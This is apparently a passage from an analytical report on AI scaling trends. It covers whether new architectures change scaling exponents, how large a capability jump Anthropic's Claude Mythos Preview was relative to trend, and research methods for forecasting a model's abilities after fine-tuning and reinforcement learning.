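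Chen and colleagues attribute the growing gains to better use of a model's depth. In a standard transformer, the representation gets larger from layer to layer, so each later layer changes it by a smaller proportion. The operator counteracts this. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, so many layers may contribute little early in training, and growing the network delays the compute spent on them. If both kinds of waste are worse in deeper models, and larger compute budgets call for deeper models, then removing the waste should help more as compute grows. The operator's gain stopped growing when the researchers made models wider but not deeper, which directly supports this explanation.

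#### The comparison with GPT-3

To test their curve at a larger scale, they trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs. It scored 0.3865 on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 has an estimated score of 0.3852 and took 2.31 × 10^22 FLOPs to train, almost 19 times as many.

Most of that difference is probably not due to the new architecture. The two models learned from different data, and the GPT-3 score comes from a separate evaluation, so Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative. They estimate that the new architecture's gain over an ordinary transformer with the same data and modern training methods is 1.8 by loss and 2.5 to 3.5 by CORE score. By that estimate, the ordinary transformer would also have matched this GPT-3 model with five to eight times less compute.

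Their fitted curves imply a gain of 2.7, measured by loss, at 10^25 FLOPs. That would be valuable to a company spending billions on training, but it is small compared with the transformer's gain. The slopes measured by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 1.9 with each tenfold increase in compute. The same factor is about 1.1 for the growing models and 1.26 for MoE in Tian's formula.

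#### Combining loops with experts

*SMELT* (2026) reports a similar trend for a looped MoE model. Comparisons of looped and ordinary models often reach opposite conclusions because researchers hold different things constant. A looped model tends to perform better than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, because it uses more compute, but worse than one that uses the same compute, because it then has fewer distinct parameters.

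Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can repeat layers while keeping compute and parameter count about the same. In one experiment, researchers ran the middle six of 12 layers twice, narrowed the model from 1,280 to 1,056 numbers per token to save compute, and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameters. They also kept the memory needed for earlier tokens about the same. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design saved 6.8% to 18.0% of training compute, with larger savings at larger budgets. But Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, points out that the looped and standard models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the saving comes from the combined changes and can't be credited to looping alone.

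### The argument that exponents are fixed

If the scaling exponent is the same for every variant of the transformer, these growing gains must eventually level off. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it is, and that new designs change only the coefficients. They write the loss of a large, well-trained model as

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time (adjusted for the learning rate), m is the model's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The argument has five steps:

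1. A model's predictions go through a softmax. As they become more confident, the training signal weakens in a way that makes the first term fall as τ^(−1/3), whatever the details of the data.
2. A model represents more features than its width has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, which causes an error proportional to 1/m.
3. Layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, leaving an error proportional to 1/ℓ.
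4. The number of parameters N grows as m²·ℓ. In the best shape, width and depth grow together, each as the cube root of N, so the second and third terms fall as N^(−1/3).
5. If every training step uses new text, the first term falls as D^(−1/3). As in the Chinchilla rule, N and D should both grow as C^(1/2), so the gap to the floor falls as C^(−1/6).

On this account, a design that lowers the gap by 10% has the same effect at any scale as using about 1.9 times the compute ((1/0.9)^6 ≈ 1.88). Liu and Gore expect this to hold for both MoE and looped transformers if the three mechanisms stay the same.

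Liu and Gore's formula fits three existing families of models well, including the one Hoffmann and colleagues trained. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, close to one third. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because one family covers few sizes and another varies the two together. All three families consist of ordinary dense transformers, so the fit doesn't test whether a new design can change the exponents. Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis and allow that designs with better exponents may exist.

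### An experiment to separate the two views

Chen and colleagues trained the growing model at 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs but extrapolated the ordinary transformer's curve to that budget, so the gain of 1.8 is partly a prediction. The measured gains cover only a hundredfold range of compute, and over a range that narrow, a temporary effect in small models could look like a steeper slope.

The most direct test would be to train both designs, tuned separately, at several budgets up to about 10^23 FLOPs. Chen's fits imply a gain of roughly 2.2 at the largest budget. If Liu and Gore are right, the gain should stop growing at a smaller one.

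Researchers could test the mechanism with less compute by holding the width fixed, training models with different numbers of layers until they stop improving, and measuring how the loss falls with depth. Liu and Gore found that the error of a simplified network with ℓ layers falls as 1/ℓ if the layers average out one another's errors, but as 1/ℓ³ if they act as successive steps of one smooth process. If growth or the boundary operator moved a model towards the second case, Chen's steeper curve would be real, and Liu and Gore's theory would explain it.

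Wang proposes comparing two designs on two tasks. If scaling exponents depend on how well a design suits a task, the design that improves faster on one task could improve more slowly on the other. Some evidence for this comes from an artificial language with a nested structure, on which convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers.

### Choosing a design from small runs

A developer who wants to find the next transformer has to decide which designs deserve a large run, and a small test can give the wrong answer for several reasons:

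- **Size.** The Evolved Transformer won at the smallest sizes and lost at larger ones.
- **Training length.** The dense model was ahead of Ling-mini-beta early in training, so a short run would have favored it.
- **Tuning.** When Chen and colleagues gave the model with the boundary operator the ordinary transformer's settings, its steeper slope disappeared.
- **The measure.** Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 design that reduces the memory attention needs. It offered little benefit in the small models of the time, which had memory to spare, but became important in larger ones.

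Testing at several sizes, with enough text and separate tuning, addresses the first three problems, as Tian's successful forecast shows. It also multiplies the compute needed to try an idea, so a laboratory can test only a few candidates this way. Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments without frontier-scale runs. Josephson partly agrees, but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most outside researchers can afford. The researchers best able to identify the next scale-dependent design are therefore likely to work at companies that would keep it secret.

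## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump with undisclosed causes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend line Anthropic had fitted to its earlier models. Anthropic attributed the gains to research advances that it would not describe, so outsiders know more about the size of the jump than about its cause. Because the model was unusually good at breaking into software, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work.

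Anthropic had some warning of the jump, because early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company arranged a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Outsiders who followed the trend in released models had no such warning.

### The slope-ratio method

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview measures progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This version (AECI) covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

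To check whether progress had sped up, Anthropic did the following:

1. It took each model's best score across its reasoning settings, kept only the Anthropic models that had set a new company record, and plotted their scores against time.
2. It chose one of these models as a breakpoint and fitted one straight line before it and another after it.
3. It divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pace hadn't changed.

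Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and about 4.3. These are the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Mythos Preview is the only record-setting model after Opus 4.6, so its score largely determines the later slope in the second row.

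### Why one new model makes the ratio unstable

Suppose a company's models have been improving by 15 points a year. Its latest model scores 150, exactly on trend, and two months later a new one scores 157. The line through these two points rises by 7 points in a sixth of a year, or 42 points a year, so the ratio is 42/15, or 2.8. Small changes to this invented example have large effects:

| Change to the example | Later slope | Ratio |
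|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 2.8 |
| The new model scores 154 | 24 | 1.6 |
| The new model scores 160 | 60 | 4.0 |
| The new model comes out a month later | 28 | 1.9 |
| The later line starts one model earlier | 25 | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that the earlier model scored 146.25, also on trend, three months before the one that scored 150.

An error of three points is realistic. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The interval is wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's level precisely. Anthropic calculated its intervals by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks, so they don't account for how the score might have changed with different kinds of tests. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

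The date is also partly arbitrary. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, only 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and six weeks before the announcement.

A more basic problem is that the method divides a one-off step by the time since the last release. In the example, the new model came out two months after the previous one and is 4.5 points above the old trend. If it had come out after six months with the same lead, the ratio would be 1.6. For a single new model, the distance above the old trend is a better measure because it doesn't make a short gap between releases look like fast progress.

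Anthropic reported that distance nine days later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it. OpenAI's o1 had been well over a year ahead of the non-reasoning trend, so Mythos Preview was a much smaller jump by this measure. However, the two figures come from different versions of the index.

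### Human research or a larger model?

Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether its own AI models had sped up the research behind Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

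The company also had less direct reasons. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that even this gain would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Mythos Preview couldn't have contributed much to its own development in any case. Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major discovery by itself and found that they were overstated.

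This explanation covers who made the advances but not what they were. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. Leaked information also suggested this, describing Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models larger than the Opus series.

If size explains the gain, Mythos Preview was a jump compared with the trend over time but perhaps not the trend in compute, because Anthropic would have moved further along its existing scaling curve than it usually does between releases. A new method would instead have raised the score for the same compute. Both size and a new method could have contributed, since researchers often have to solve new problems before a larger model trains well.

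Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Training compute.** With compute figures for Mythos Preview and several Opus models, outsiders could plot AECI against compute. If Mythos Preview fell on the curve through the Opus models, size would be enough to explain its score.
- **A controlled comparison.** Anthropic could train an Opus-sized model with the new recipe and a Mythos-sized model with the old one. This would be the best test but also the most expensive.
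- **Later models of the old size.** A new method should eventually improve smaller models too, while the benefit of size should stay with the larger ones.

Only the third kind of evidence is public, and it is mixed. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after it, both stayed on the old trend. That slightly favors size as the explanation, but Anthropic may not have had time to apply a new method to them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was the first Opus model above the old trend. A new method could explain this, but so could training on outputs from a Mythos model or an increase in the size of Opus.

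Results on individual tests can also differ from the overall index. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic reran it in June on identical hardware, Opus 4.6 achieved a speedup of about 31 times, compared with 61 for Mythos Preview and 51 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's gain over Opus 4.6 was therefore about two thirds of Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.8 achieved only 33, mostly because it tended to stop optimizing too early.

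### The lead on cybersecurity tests

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracks these skills across models with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

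The interval for Mythos Preview includes the five-month lead on Anthropic's general index, so the model's cybersecurity skills may not have jumped further than its other abilities.

Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says this was because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and because many of the benchmarks were so easy that neither model could score much higher. The gap became clear after researchers released harder tests.

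The advantage didn't immediately reach the Opus series. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks. Opus 4.8, released seven weeks later, succeeded in 16.6%. Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, succeeded in 36.7%.

Finding unknown weaknesses is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weaker. Across 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, the number of newly recorded serious weaknesses was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they were also searching much harder, and the increase can't show how far ahead of trend the model was. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with several other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

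### What happened to the trend afterwards

When Anthropic published the slope ratios, it said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. Later models give a fairly clear answer for the following five months. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so the table gives the scores from two stages:

| Model | Announced | AECI in June or July | AECI in September |
|---|---|---|---|
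| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 158.9 | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | – | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, a rate of about 14 points a year, which is close to the old slope of 13.6. The gain would have been almost 12 points if progress had continued at 67.4 points a year, and 5 points at 28.8 a year. Uncertainty in the scores could account for the difference between 2.4 and 5, but probably not between 2.4 and 12.

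Scores for later models are comparable only if they come from the same calculation. The September update lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, more than the difference between some models. Comparing the June score for Mythos 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would make it look as if Anthropic had made almost no progress. On the September scale, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 after twelve weeks, a rate of about 11 points a year.

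In July, Anthropic still described the evidence as inconclusive. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time event that shifted the trend line upward without making it steeper. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, also found results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, though it relied partly on information from Anthropic. The best forecast after April would therefore have been the old slope from the new level.

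This result does little to favor either explanation for the jump, because either a single increase in model size or a single improvement in method would produce a lasting shift of this kind. It does, however, count against the idea that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research enough for each new model to be further from the trend than the last.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are impressive, but they can't be converted into points on the index, so they don't settle whether the slope stayed the same.

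#### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

Compared with progress across the whole industry, the jump looks smaller. Epoch AI used its public ECI data as of September 1 to fit a line to the record-setting reasoning models from all companies, and found steady progress of 14 points a year. Mythos Preview isn't in the data, but Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, scored 162.5, only half a point above the line, though Epoch AI included Fable 5 when fitting it.

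Opus 4.6 was about two points below the same line when it came out in February. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after Mythos Preview, scored 161.7, almost as much as Fable 5. Much of Anthropic's jump may therefore have been catching up with its competitors. A forecaster who followed the industry's best models would have been less surprised by Mythos Preview than one who followed only Anthropic's.

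The public data also show no general acceleration after April. No model released between June 9 and the end of August beat Fable 5, while the line rose to about 165. A pause of that length isn't unusual, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record in early 2025.

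## Forecasting a fine-tuned model from its base model

Anthropic learned from early training results that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Developers would like to predict a large model's capabilities before they pay to train or post-train it, and researchers have tested several ways to do this.

Forecasting a fine-tuned model from its base model is easier when the training method has been used before. A company that has applied reinforcement learning to five base models can use those results to predict what it will do for a sixth. Someone forecasting o1 in 2020 would have had no such results, because nobody had yet made the method work on a large language model. Researchers have mostly tested the easier case, a known method on a new model.

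### Fine-tuning a small model to predict a larger one

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues created a trend by fine-tuning small models on the task. A model that fails with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after training on thousands, and training on more examples allows weaker models to succeed.

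They used pre-training loss to measure how strong a model was, and described its score as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the skill appears. A sets how fast the score rises once the loss falls below E. The value of E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C to fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70, the formula gives:

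| Examples | Loss at which the skill appears |
|---|---|
| 10,000, in fine-tuning | 2.16 |
| 1,000, in fine-tuning | 2.05 |
| 100, in fine-tuning | 1.93 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.78 |

A laboratory whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first two thresholds and extrapolate to the last.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to copies of OpenLLaMA, an open transformer with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, they predicted E to within 0.1. They then left out the stronger copies to see how early the forecast would have worked:

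| Task | Compute of the first model with the skill, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores looked much further ahead, but it needed small models that sometimes succeeded.

The researchers also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. By their formula, the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which corresponds to roughly 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), or 4.6 times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss, which they counted as a success, could mean misjudging the necessary size by almost a factor of three, although many of their errors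 were much smaller.

Although this experiment uses fine-tuning, it tests what a known pre-training recipe will do at a larger scale. It can also help a developer choose between recipes. The method correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would acquire the MMLU skill at a higher loss than the first. But Snell and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for other architectures or for models trained by distillation. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused, or bring out an ability the model already has.

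### Giving small models part of the solution

Another way to get a useful signal from weak models is to make the test easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models hints and measured how the scores rose with the hint level H. At H = 0, the test is unchanged. They tried three kinds of hint:

- In truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, and H is the share included.
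- In masking, the prompt includes a worked solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the share left visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution helps to choose every token. Before the softmax, a model has a score for each possible token, called a logit. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model taking the test.

They then fitted a single formula for accuracy as a function of both compute and hint level:

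accuracy = max(F, A₀ + (A₁ − A₀)·σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in InstructGPT's reward model. A₀ and A₁ are the bottom and top of the curve, and F is the score at which weak models level off. The fit also determines the three β values.

Compute and hints are in the same sum, so more of one can substitute for the other. Suppose that A₀ and F are 0, A₁ is 1, and the β values are 1.5, 6 and −34.5. Raising H by 0.25 then has the same effect as ten times the compute:

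| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10^20 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 10^21 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The scores without hints are so low that small measurement errors could make almost any curve fit. The scores with hints show much more clearly how accuracy grows with compute. Together, the two sets of scores imply that a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs will score 50% without hints.

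The main test used Delphi, a series of base models trained with one recipe on 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored 2% or less. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and only the models of up to 10^20 FLOPs. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points, and a curve fitted to just the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high.

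This forecast covers a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with fourfold for Snell and colleagues, and predicts a skill that the small models almost completely lacked. It stayed accurate across nine different choices of small models, with an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6. But the researchers needed several training runs at each compute budget. With the original Delphi series, which had only one run at most budgets, the average error was 10.2 points.

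Logit mixing also needs a good teacher with the same vocabulary as the model being tested. Truncation and masking need no such teacher, but very weak models can't make much use of them. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when the prompt included the whole solution apart from the answer. When forecasting more than a tenfold increase in compute, masking alone gave predictions that were too low and truncation alone gave ones that were too high, but the average of the two was accurate.

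The researchers applied this average to post-trained Qwen and Gemma models on AIME problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

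All of these forecasts are for larger models in an existing series, so they test a known method at a new scale. None uses a base model to predict the performance of its post-trained version. A developer planning to use a new kind of post-training would have to apply it to several small models first and fit the formula to those. van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that hints require correct worked solutions, which will be harder to obtain for problems that current models can't solve.

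### The best score at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the score that only about the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, did test whether forecasts survive changes in post-training. Their formula uses only the base model's pre-training compute:

score = y₀ + M·σ(a + b·z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of that compute, y₀ is the lowest possible value of the curve, and M is the most that compute can add to y₀. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOPs, the fitted curves give 83% on instruction following, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

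They divided the models into four periods by date, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models in each period and compared it with the scores of models in the next. If nothing has changed, 98% of the newer models should score on or below the curve. If only 90% do, developers have found ways to get more from the same compute.

The share stayed within two points of 98% on four of the six tests, which cover knowledge, science and general reasoning. Too many new models exceeded the curve on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The older curves still held for most tests, and mathematics was again the main exception.

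R1 shows why such a fit fails when a new training method appears. It has the same base model as V3, so the curve gives the same forecast for both, yet R1 scored about twice as high on the 2024 AIME. A curve fitted to models like V3 describes the best results developers had achieved with the methods of the time and has no term for later methods. A better architecture would cause the same problem by making each FLOP of pre-training more productive. Zhang and colleagues would detect either change only after the jump, when too many new models exceeded the curve, and would then fit it again.

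In mathematics, the curve fitted to models up to June 2024 already failed for models from the following three months. This was well before R1's release, so R1 didn't cause that first break.

The four stable results are also less impressive than they seem, because a fairly crude forecast can pass this test. Averaged over all six tests, the share of later models below the curve was 2.2 points off its target, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that doesn't use compute. Using compute therefore does improve the forecast.

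Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing untried methods, because developers could invent new ones between periods. The forecast worked where new methods made little difference to the best scores, but failed on mathematics, where they made a large difference.

### Choosing among base models

A developer with several base models may only need to know which will be best after post-training. The base models' scores on ordinary tests can be misleading. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the models it examined, MMLU scores before post-training correlated only weakly with scores on medical conversations afterward.

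Li and colleagues tested whether base models could pick the better of two answers to a question, which is easier for them than writing a good answer. Another model wrote both answers. One met every item on a list of requirements, and the other was about the same length but broke some of them. The 28,683 comparisons covered medicine, law, finance, complex instructions and creative writing.

Across 16 base models ranging from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, accuracy at this task correlated above 0.9 with the post-trained versions' scores. The researchers also trained three of the base models themselves, using reinforcement learning on medical conversations. The final ranking matched the prediction, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 ahead of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

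A correlation this high is easier to get when the models differ greatly in size, because the largest tend to do better on almost everything. The test may also partly measure whether a base model can handle a two-option question. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The reinforcement learning experiment is better evidence because every model got the same training, but with only three models, a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

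Programming agents are also hard to forecast, because many base models can't reliably write the commands needed to use tools and so fail every task. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), researchers at Nvidia and two universities based three tests on successful attempts by post-trained models. The tests' rankings of ten base models closely matched the rankings of their post-trained versions by score on repairing real software.

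Another possible measure is the base model's pass@k, which is how often it solves a problem in at least one of k attempts. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during training. Copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward.

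After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K problems solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18% in the runs that improved. Some repeats of the experiment at this stage didn't improve at all.

Bansal and colleagues also compared two ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on harder mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to its pre-training made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain. This counts against the idea that the gain always grows with model size, although the range of sizes is small. A forecaster who knows only a model's size or total compute would miss the effect of the extra mathematical text.

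All of these experiments test known methods on different base models. A new method might favor different ones.

### Counting successes before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can't reward a solution the model never produces, so a forecast should depend on how many successful solutions the model will produce during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a count in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*.

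They trained very small models on millions of simple puzzle games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed the switch to the hammer, then applied GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. The expected number of such groups is

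S = Σ(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the base model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at a given problem, N is the number of attempts in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups in training.

Across 400 runs, about half learned to switch when S was 35, compared with one in ten when S was about 10 and nine in ten when S was about 80. With 16 attempts in each group, a base model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts needs about 2,200 groups to reach 35 successful ones, and a model that succeeds in 0.01% needs about 22,000.

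A model may therefore fail to learn a rare solution with one training budget but learn it with a larger one. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the standard budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, and the formula had predicted 15.1. The count also explains why training became less reliable when a fixed number of attempts was divided into fewer, larger groups. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

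Even so, the count gives only a probability. In another set of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules tested, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn all nine rules and the other none.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the optimizer, the version of GRPO and the model's size. Successful groups were still the right thing to count, but the threshold changed. Someone with a substantially different recipe would have to run it to find its threshold. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters playing artificial games.

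#### Knowing the parts of a solution

A model that never produces a full solution might still have all the skills the solution requires. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether having those skills is enough, using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carried 1. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451.

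Qu fine-tuned three small models on different combinations of these skills, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations. The table shows the share of new problems they solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
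| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the third row, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. It had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. A forecaster who measured pass@k only on the test problems would have wrongly predicted no improvement.

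The models in the second row are a problem for testing skills separately. They scored 1% or less on G alone, yet they used it correctly in some longer solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that testing skills separately hasn't yet been shown to improve on a forecast from full solutions alone. Separate tests may still help a developer decide what to do next, because a model that can already perform each skill may need only a few combined examples, while a model that lacks a skill needs more training.

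Both studies test a known algorithm on new starting models. They also suggest that the disputed question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities has no single answer, since the same training can help one model a great deal and another not at all.

### Which problems will improve

An accurate forecast of a model's average score can still be wrong about which problems the model will solve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied this using eighteen training runs on two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. Different groups produced most of the runs, using different data and algorithms.

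Duan looked at competition problems that a base model solved at least once but in at most about 10% of its attempts. Mostly the same problems improved across training runs on the same base model. Because the runs differ somewhat by chance, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1 with the average gain. From how similar the runs' results were, Duan calculated that the highest expected correlation was 0.95 for the first base model and 0.91 for the second.

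Of the measurements available before training, the best predictor of the gain on a problem was how often a larger model from the same family solved it. Its correlation with the gain was 0.52 for the first base model and 0.45 for the second. This accounts for (0.52/0.95)², or 30%, of the predictable differences in gain between problems for the first model, and 24% for the second. The base model's own success rate was a weaker predictor, and combining all the measurements didn't improve the prediction.

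These measurements predicted the final success rate on each problem much better, accounting for 54% and 58% of the predictable differences. A problem that starts with a higher success rate also tends to end with one, even if training adds little. The high correlations reported by Li and colleagues are with final scores, so they may be less informative about how much each model gained.

A better guide to a new run was an earlier run on the same base model:

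| Correlation with the gains of a new run | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier run from an unrelated group of runs | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Best measurement of the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The earlier run was a better predictor than the base-model measurements for 17 of the 18 runs. Part of this advantage came from using the same estimate of the starting success rate for both runs. With separate estimates, the earlier run's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the base-model measurements.

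Results transferred poorly between the two base models. On problems that both could sometimes solve, the correlation between their average gains was only 0.25. This limits forecasts for a new base model, which has no earlier runs to draw on. For an existing base model, Duan's results suggest that a moderately different version of reinforcement learning will improve performance on many of the same problems. The results don't show what an entirely new method would do, and they leave out problems that the base model never solved, where any success would be most surprising.

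### When nobody has tried the method

With enough past results, forecasts for a known method can be very accurate. For *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their predictor uses 14 features of the training data, such as the number of near-duplicates, and 10 measurements from a 100-step trial run. On 370 runs it wasn't trained on, it predicted the final MMLU score to within 3 points 95.1% of the time.

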